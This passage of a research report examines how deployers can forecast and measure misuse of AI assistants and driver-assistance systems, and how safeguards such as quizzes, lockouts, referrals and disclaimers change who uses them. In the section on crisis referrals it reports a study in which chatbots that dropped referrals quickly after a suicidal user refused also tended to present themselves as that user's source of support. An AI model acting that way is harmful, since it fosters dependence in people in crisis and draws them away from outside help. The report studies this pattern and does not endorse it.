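A deployer can also check a user's age more easily than their ability to judge an answer, because users' ratings of their own AI literacy are a poor guide to that ability.

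A chatbot is also a less stable product than a drug. Every lovastatin tablet of a given dose is the same, but a chatbot's answer depends on how the question is worded, and its developer may replace the model within months. A study of last year's users and model may therefore not predict much about this year's. Most of the harm from a badly chosen drug also falls on the person who takes it, whereas bad wiring done with a chatbot's help can burn down a neighbour's flat.

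Predicting use is in one respect easier for AI companies than for drug makers. A chatbot's developer receives every question its users ask, whereas a drug maker rarely knows why someone bought a packet of tablets. The developer can also give access to a random group, or change the product for half its users, at very little cost.

### Legal duties to foresee misuse

The EU's AI Act will require some of this forecasting, but the requirement does not apply yet. Under *Article 9*, the provider of a high-risk AI system will have to evaluate the risks of both its intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", along with any further risks that appear in data collected once the system is on the market. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring and education. The provider will also have to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the organisation using the system.

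The EU has postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The amending law, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The rules will start to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 December 2027 and to AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

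The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse covers interaction with other systems as well as human behaviour. The intended purpose includes what the provider says in its advertising, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*. A company that forbids medical use in its terms but promotes it in commercials would therefore have trouble claiming that medical use was never intended. (The Act calls a company that offers its own chatbot to the public a *provider*. It keeps *deployer* for organisations and people who use an AI system professionally.)

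The duty is weaker than it first appears. Article 9 requires providers to estimate the risks of misuse, but its sentence requiring measures against risks refers only to those from intended use. Under *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, providers should also take measures against foreseeable misuse and describe such misuse in the instructions, but they need not train the model further to deal with it. Instructions may help a hospital that buys a system, but they are unlikely to reach a member of the public worried about a lump.

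General-purpose chatbots fit these rules badly. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers were already trying to reduce their obligations by excluding high-risk uses in their terms. But people ask chatbots about their health regardless of the terms. The Act also defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity and doesn't mention what people would otherwise have done, so a provider could follow Article 9 carefully and still not know whether its system had made anyone safer.

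Carmakers have a more specific guide in ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, either because a system's design has limits or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. For example, Ford designed BlueCruise not to slow for stopped cars at high speed. Under the standard, engineers should look for both known and unknown dangerous situations and reduce them. It doesn't cover deliberate tampering with the system.

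Under this approach, a carmaker would consider foreseeable misuses such as looking at a phone or switching the system on where it doesn't work well. But even a thorough list of misuses is only the first step of the forecast. To choose between a camera that checks the driver's eyes and a better map of suitable roads, the carmaker also needs to know how common each misuse will be.

### Measuring use after launch

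Once people are using a system, its developer can update the forecast with counts of actual use. Suppose the electrical company classifies 400 tasks from its first week and finds 120 from electricians, 200 small jobs and 80 dangerous ones. It can combine these counts with its forecast by treating the test panel as a number of earlier observations. If the panel counts as 100, the totals become 190, 225 and 85, and the predicted harm rate rises from 0.57% to 1.34%. If the company trusts its panel more and counts it as 1,000, the prediction rises only to 0.84%. The panel wasn't a random sample of users, so the company should give it little weight.

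Anthropic built a system called Clio to do this kind of counting without having staff read private chats. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how Clio might leak personal information, describes the steps. A language model briefly summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries and removes any group with too few conversations or users. A model describes each remaining group, and Clio checks the description for private information.

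Removing small groups protects people's privacy, but it can also hide rare uses. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is about some dangerous activity. A sample of a million conversations would include about 10 of these, and a minimum group size of 50 would remove them or leave them inside a broader topic. But people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, and one in 100,000 of those would be 180,000 messages a week.

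A developer should also limit how closely it describes its riskiest users. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that grouped data could reveal sensitive information about a community without identifying anyone in it. For example, the data could show that people in one small town often ask about a particular drug.

Anthropic's Economic Index uses Clio to match conversations to a US government list of work tasks. In the first edition, from February 2025, about 37% of conversations involved computing and mathematics. The share of conversations in which people handed over a whole task with little discussion rose from 27% to 39% over about eight months, ending in September 2025. Deployers can use this share to help predict complacency, because people who hand over a whole task may check less of the work.

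But task categories don't distinguish between kinds of user. A professional developer and the clinic manager with the booking website would both appear under web development, and their harm rates could be very different. Later editions have Claude estimate how much education a request reflects and whether the task succeeded. These estimates help, but Claude makes them from the conversation alone, so if the clinic's website appears to work, the task will look like a success even if anyone can read the patients' notes.

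OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use had similar strengths and gaps. Automated classifiers sorted more than a million conversations by topic, so researchers didn't have to read them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in the year to June 2025, so a forecast based on the earlier mix would have been badly out of date by then. About 4% of messages concerned programming, and about 6% concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care, a category that doesn't separate questions about protein powder from questions about chest pain.

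The study left out business accounts, people who said they were under 18, and people who had opted out of letting their chats be used for training. If people with something to hide are more likely to opt out, the study would undercount misuse. Like the Economic Index, it couldn't show what people did with the answers or what they would have done without ChatGPT.

A deployer can fill some of these gaps without reading more chats. It could ask a random sample of users, a few days after they used the assistant, what they did and what they would have done without it. For the electrical assistant, it could pay for inspections of a few hundred finished jobs. It could also survey people who were offered the assistant but never used it, since they don't appear in the logs.

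### When the forecast changes the users

Publishing a forecast may change who uses a system and for what, which the discussion so far has ignored. For example, people may read a published safety figure and use it to decide what to attempt. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and co-authors called this *performative prediction*, because the prediction helps to produce the data that will later test it. In their notation, a system θ leads to a population D(θ), so replacing θ also changes who uses the system and for what tasks.

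Suppose the electrical company publishes its harm rate every quarter. Homeowners bring more dangerous jobs when the published rate is lower, so suppose the actual rate is 2% minus half the published rate. If the company first publishes its panel's 0.57%, the actual rate is 1.72%. When it publishes 1.72%, homeowners become more cautious and the actual rate falls to 1.14%. The next result is 1.43%, and the figures settle at about 1.33%.

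At that point the company publishes a rate of 1.33%, and the actual rate is also 1.33%. Perdomo and co-authors call such a prediction *performatively stable*, meaning that it is the best prediction for the population that results from publishing it. They proved that repeated updating reaches such a point if people respond weakly enough to each change and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. In this example, if the actual rate moved by more than one point for every one-point change in the published rate, each correction would overshoot by more than the last.

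A stable forecast may not lead to the least harm. Publishing a forecast of 2% would deter more of the dangerous jobs, and the actual rate would be 1%. That forecast would be false, so the company would have to find an honest way to discourage those jobs.

### When badly served users leave

Users also respond to their own experience. In 2018, Tatsunori Hashimoto and co-authors modelled groups of users who leave a system when it serves them badly. In their model, a group's size next month is the number of users who stay plus a fixed number of newcomers, and fewer stay if the system makes more errors for that group.

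Suppose 100 electricians and 100 homeowners join the assistant each month, and that 90% of electricians but only 50% of homeowners stay from one month to the next. The numbers settle at 1,000 electricians and 200 homeowners. Half of the people who try the assistant are homeowners, but they make up only a sixth of its users at any time after that. If the developer then improves the assistant for its average user, the changes will mostly help electricians, and still more homeowners may leave.

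Hashimoto and co-authors showed that minimising the average error can widen a gap between groups in this way, even if the system starts out fair. They proposed training the system to do well for the worst-served users instead, without needing to know which group anyone belongs to. In a test with a tool that suggests the next words as people type, this made users from the minority group more satisfied.

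Under the model, a falling harm rate can mislead a deployer. The assistant may have become safer, or the people it endangered may have left. In the example, 1,200 homeowners try the assistant each year, but a count on any given day would find only 200.

But people leave only if they notice that something is wrong. An electrician will often spot bad advice immediately, while a homeowner whose new socket works has no reason to complain. If 95% of homeowners stay each month because the answers sound convincing, their number settles at 2,000, or two-thirds of all users. The people least able to judge the assistant would then gradually become a larger share of its users, and the company would see excellent retention. To find out which is happening, the company would have to inspect the wiring of both the homeowners who stayed and those who left.

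## Which safeguards change who uses a system and how they use it?

A company that finds homeowners using its assistant to rewire their kitchens could test them before giving them access, monitor how they use it, or try to change what they believe it can do. All of these can reduce harm, but some also turn away people who would have used the assistant well.

### Tests and checks on entry

Tesla's supervised self-driving system reached the Netherlands in April 2026, and drivers there must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch it on. Stumpf reports in *Tesla Drivers Must Pass A Quiz To Enable FSD In Europe* that the quiz has two questions. One asks the driver to pick the picture in which the system is active, and the other asks whether the driver is responsible for safety while it is on. The tutorial and quiz help Tesla meet a UN regulation that requires drivers to learn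 what such a system can do, so that they don't overestimate it.

The quiz question about the picture addresses a real confusion. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 owners, who tended to think their car kept helping when they steered a little themselves, even if it stopped. The other question, about responsibility, has an obvious answer, and people can know they are responsible and still go to sleep. Popa's *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026) quotes an owner who would probably pass the quiz but sleeps while the system is running, and who says "the taboo has fallen away" as the system has improved.

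Nobody seems to have measured whether the quiz changes who uses the system or how they drive. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres without any relevant incidents. At the American rate for manually driven Teslas, we would expect about three major collisions over that distance. Having none is encouraging, but there would be about a one in 20 chance of that even if the system made no difference. RDW also doesn't define a relevant incident, and the quiz is only one of several safeguards.

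There is even less evidence about other entry checks for AI systems. An age check, unlike a driving test, does not measure whether the people who pass have the skill they will need, such as judging a chatbot's answers. An identity check may deter people who fear being traced, but it would not have stopped the activist who used stolen access to Claude. A paid tier can leave a riskier mix of users, as the electrical company's fee did. The best-tested entry checks are probably those for medicines, such as the web application that screened people for statin use, because researchers compared its results with clinicians' decisions.

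### Who gives up at the barrier?

A barrier can deter careful people while letting determined ones through. Suppose the electrical company replaces its fee with a 20-minute form that deters the same people. Half of those who want to replace a switch give up, but only a tenth of those who want to rewire a kitchen do. As before, 1% of the small jobs and 5% of the dangerous ones cause harm.

| | People with small jobs | People with dangerous jobs | Harms among users | Harm rate |
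|---|---|---|---|---|
| No form | 800 | 200 | 18 | 1.8% |
| With the form | 400 | 180 | 13 | 2.2% |

The form reduces the total number of harms among users, but the people who gave up on it may still do the work. Suppose the 20 with dangerous jobs hire an electrician, whose work has a 1% chance of causing harm. If all 400 people with small jobs go ahead without help, each with a 1.5% chance of harm, they add 6 harms and the total rises to about 19. The form reduces total harm only if more than a fifth of the people with small jobs decide not to do them.

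The company could do better by asking one question about the job and sending only the people with dangerous jobs to an electrician. That would spare 800 people a form that doesn't help them.

Barriers do the most harm when people have no other source of help. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed 53 people who had used a chatbot in a mental health crisis. About 89% said that chatbots were always or often available to them, while helplines ranked fairly low. The respondents had all chosen a chatbot, so they don't represent everyone in crisis, but an identity check in the middle of the night could leave some of them without help.

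### Alerts and lockouts

Safeguards on conduct can avoid this problem by admitting every user and responding to what they do. But people also learn how the safeguard works. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) followed 14 first-time users of partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles.

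If a driver did not respond to a reminder in time, the car gave stronger warnings, and eventually it slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the rate at which they escalated fell by 64%. Yet around the time of each alert, drivers looked away more, did more unrelated things and had both hands off the wheel more often. The car measured force on the steering wheel, not attention, and drivers had learned to meet that requirement, so the fall in escalations did not show that they were paying more attention.

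Drivers may also look away more because they trust the car to alert them. Over the weeks, they took their hands off the wheel again sooner after an alert ended, as we would expect if the alerts made them feel safe. But they may have just grown more comfortable with Autopilot, and the study had no comparison group without alerts.

Lockouts are better targeted than a quiz, because they exclude people for what they have just done. Only four of the 14 drivers were locked out, and one of them received 12 of the 16 lockouts. That driver could use Autopilot again on the next trip, and doesn't seem to have learned much from being locked out. The reminders were less well targeted, since about half went to drivers who had at least one hand on the wheel.

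Newer systems also monitor the driver's eyes. According to RDW, the Dutch version of Tesla's system checks that the driver is looking at the road and ready to take the wheel, and it temporarily locks out drivers who are repeatedly inattentive. Popa says that some American owners have found ways to fool Tesla's camera. The European Transport Safety Council's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) raised serious concerns about systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel or that start manoeuvres themselves.

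After the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB (2026) recommended monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road and distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to allow less speeding. A firm speed cap would be harder to work around than an alert, because drivers would have to slow down or switch the system off. These proposals are sensible, but nobody has yet shown how much they would help.

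### Keeping the driver involved

Systems can also make it easier for people to do their share of the work. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver makes a small steering adjustment, while the General Motors and Tesla systems in IIHS's survey of 1,260 owners stop steering. IIHS showed the owners videos filmed from the driver's seat and asked what they would do.

On an empty road, both groups were about equally likely to say they would put their hands on the wheel. When the car was passing a truck whose trailer was touching the lane line, owners of the shared-steering systems were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. When the truck had been weaving, they were 48% less likely.

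IIHS suggests, plausibly, that drivers hesitate to steer if they then have to switch the system back on. Owners of both kinds of system tended to believe that theirs kept helping when they steered, so the difference probably comes more from habit than from belief. But owners chose their cars, and in IIHS's earlier survey, Tesla and Cadillac owners were much more comfortable than Nissan owners with treating the car as self-driving, so selection could explain some of the gap. The later survey also measured only what people said they would do. Still, shared steering is an attractive safeguard because it doesn't exclude any drivers.

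### Referring people to a professional

Many chatbots already refer people in danger to someone else. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. In each one, a simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts. Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. By contrast, about 48% of the commercial apps in an earlier test never sent suicidal users to emergency services, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*

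In the script, the user then refused help up to ten times. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped recommending help almost immediately, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through 9.94 refusals. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner. Chatbots that stopped sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the person's source of support.

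Repeating a referral isn't always better. The Claude models rarely repeated it, but they asked about the user's safety nearly every time the user refused help. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral but rarely asked about safety once the user had changed the subject. Only 2% of the replies that urged people to get help asked what was stopping them. Someone who can't afford a therapist or is afraid of the police needs a different answer from someone who just wants to keep talking. Because the users were simulated, Nepal and colleagues couldn't show which approach gets more people to accept help, or whether repeated referrals drive them away.

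A company can instead have a person contact the user. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) tested this with Sona, a mental health chatbot, in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*. Clinicians first tried to contact people about 11 minutes after an alert, but they reached only 25 of the 81 people flagged (31%) in the first phase and 73 of 172 (42%) in the second, after adding text messages and longer hours. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know whether the calls prevented any harm or whether the prospect of a call made some people hide how they felt.

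Optional safeguards also have a selection problem. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, launched in May 2026, puts struggling users in touch with someone they have chosen. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that a person in crisis may find it hard to set up. The feature may therefore reach users who plan ahead and have someone to name, but miss the most isolated.

Referrals can also become so common that people learn little from them. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), four chatbots from mid-2025 recommended a medical professional in 97% of 908 answers. Their advice was stronger in urgent cases, but a third of the questions described symptoms that people could at first manage at home. Even if every answer without a referral was to one of those questions, the chatbots recommended a professional in at least 91%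 of their answers to them, sometimes only if the symptoms got worse.

### Warnings and friction

A disclaimer states a chatbot's limits without telling people what to do. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that disclaimers have been disappearing from medical answers. How much this matters depends on whether disclaimers work.

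The best test here is *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which randomly assigned 400 people to see GPT-4o's advice in one of four forms. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing the advice. About half the advice was deliberately bad. The table covers logic questions where the person's first answer differed from GPT-4o's.

| What people saw | Followed advice that would have helped | Rejected advice that would not have helped |
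|---|---|---|
| The advice alone | 66% | 44% |
| The advice and a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% |
| The advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| An argument that left out the answer | 58% | 63% |

Only the reminder clearly improved people's overall judgement. Nothing clearly improved it on a second task, estimating the number of objects in a picture. A reminder may also lose its effect once people have seen it hundreds of times.

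Highlighting helped people reject bad advice but seems to have led some to reject good advice too. If following bad advice and rejecting good advice are equally harmful, these figures imply that highlighting is worthwhile only when the chatbot is wrong in at least 44% of disagreements. A good chatbot will usually be wrong less often than that, so highlighting could do more harm than good. The 44% threshold is very rough because the fall in the use of good advice was not statistically significant.

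People also adapt to friction. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six designs on 24 people doing short writing tasks. One design required a prompt of at least 20 words, and another hid the answer again after 15 seconds. All six made the work slower and harder, but people also felt that the writing was more their own. In early testing, a minimum length was easy to get around with padding, so the researchers blocked repeated text. Like the Tesla drivers, people can work to satisfy the rule without thinking about the answer.

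Other studies of disclaimers are weaker. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 medical conversations and found mixed effects on whether they would seek a second opinion. Making the chatbot tentative also made little difference, because people still thought it sounded confident. The conversations differed in several ways, so the survey can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer.

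Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found that the position of a disclaimer had no significant effect. Some of the 52 participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more, so a warning can occasionally backfire. But participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, which suggests that the question about influence was a poor measure.

Jin's text message to drivers worked better than most of these warnings, perhaps because it went to people who were already misbehaving and mentioned a real penalty.

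A product's name may affect beliefs more than a disclaimer does, because people see the name before they decide to buy. Stumpf reports that Tesla has renamed its systems in some markets to avoid trouble with regulators. Researchers could compare buyers and their driving before and after a name change, though they would have to account for any software updates released at the same time.

### Telling people how good a system is

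*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 330 people made 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake. They could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. The good systems were designed to be right 90% of the time and the bad ones 15%. Some people saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. The score was useful, but a third of the bad systems scored as well as the good ones.

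When six of the ten systems were bad, a system picked at random would be right 45% of the time, and one with a high score would be right 65% of the time. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so delegating would improve their accuracy only if they used the scores to choose a system.

People used the scores to avoid bad systems, and got about 0.8 more decisions right in every ten. But the scores had no clear effect on how often they delegated. When nine of the ten systems were bad, even a system with a high score was worse than the average person, yet people still delegated about a third of their decisions. An accuracy label will therefore probably steer people towards better systems, but not stop them from using AI where they shouldn't.

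Another 30 people could tell exactly which system was good, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though that system was right 90% of the time. Perhaps they trusted themselves too much or preferred to stay in control. Everyone in the experiment also learned immediately whether each decision was right, which rarely happens to someone who asks a chatbot about a lump.

### A staged release as an experiment

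Most of these studies can't separate a safeguard's effect on who signs up from its effect on what they do. A company could separate them by releasing its product in stages and choosing at random who gets which version first.

The economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman used a similar method with a South African lender. They offered loans at randomly chosen interest rates, then unexpectedly lowered the rate for some of the people who accepted. Comparing people who had accepted different offers but ended up paying the same rate isolated the effect of the offered rate on who chose to borrow.

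Suppose the electrical company wants to test a rule that an electrician must check each homeowner's plan. It randomly makes each homeowner one of three offers, with these invented results.

| What the offer said | What users got | Harms per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No check | No check | 20 |
| No check | A check, added after they signed up | 14 |
| A check | A check | 11 |

The first two rows contain the same kinds of people, so the check on their work caused the fall from 20 to 14. Everyone in the last two rows has the check, so the fall from 14 to 11 comes from a change in who signed up. If the company stops counting people who leave when it adds the check, it will mix the two effects again.

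The company can also see whether the check leads people to take more risks. If people in the second row attempt more dangerous jobs than people in the first, they are probably relying on the electrician to catch their mistakes. This could be happening even though total harm is lower.

The company also needs a fourth group that waits six months for access. If it asks everyone about their experience and past accidents beforehand, it can see how the people who accept an offer differ from those who decline. It should then compare total harm in each group, including people who declined or gave up at a barrier, because a safeguard that leads people to do the wiring alone would otherwise look successful.

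The Dutch approval shows how hard it is to do this for rare accidents. Before approving Tesla's system, RDW compared test vehicles that had it with recent Teslas that didn't, but the people driving test vehicles may not resemble ordinary customers. RDW now requires monthly safety reports instead of annual ones, which will help it spot problems sooner but won't provide a comparison group. Tesla could have created one by first switching the system on for a random half of eligible cars.

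Even then, if the system made no difference, each half would have only about three major collisions in 24 million kilometres of driving. So the regulator would also need to compare more frequent events, such as hard braking, long glances away from the road and late-night trips.
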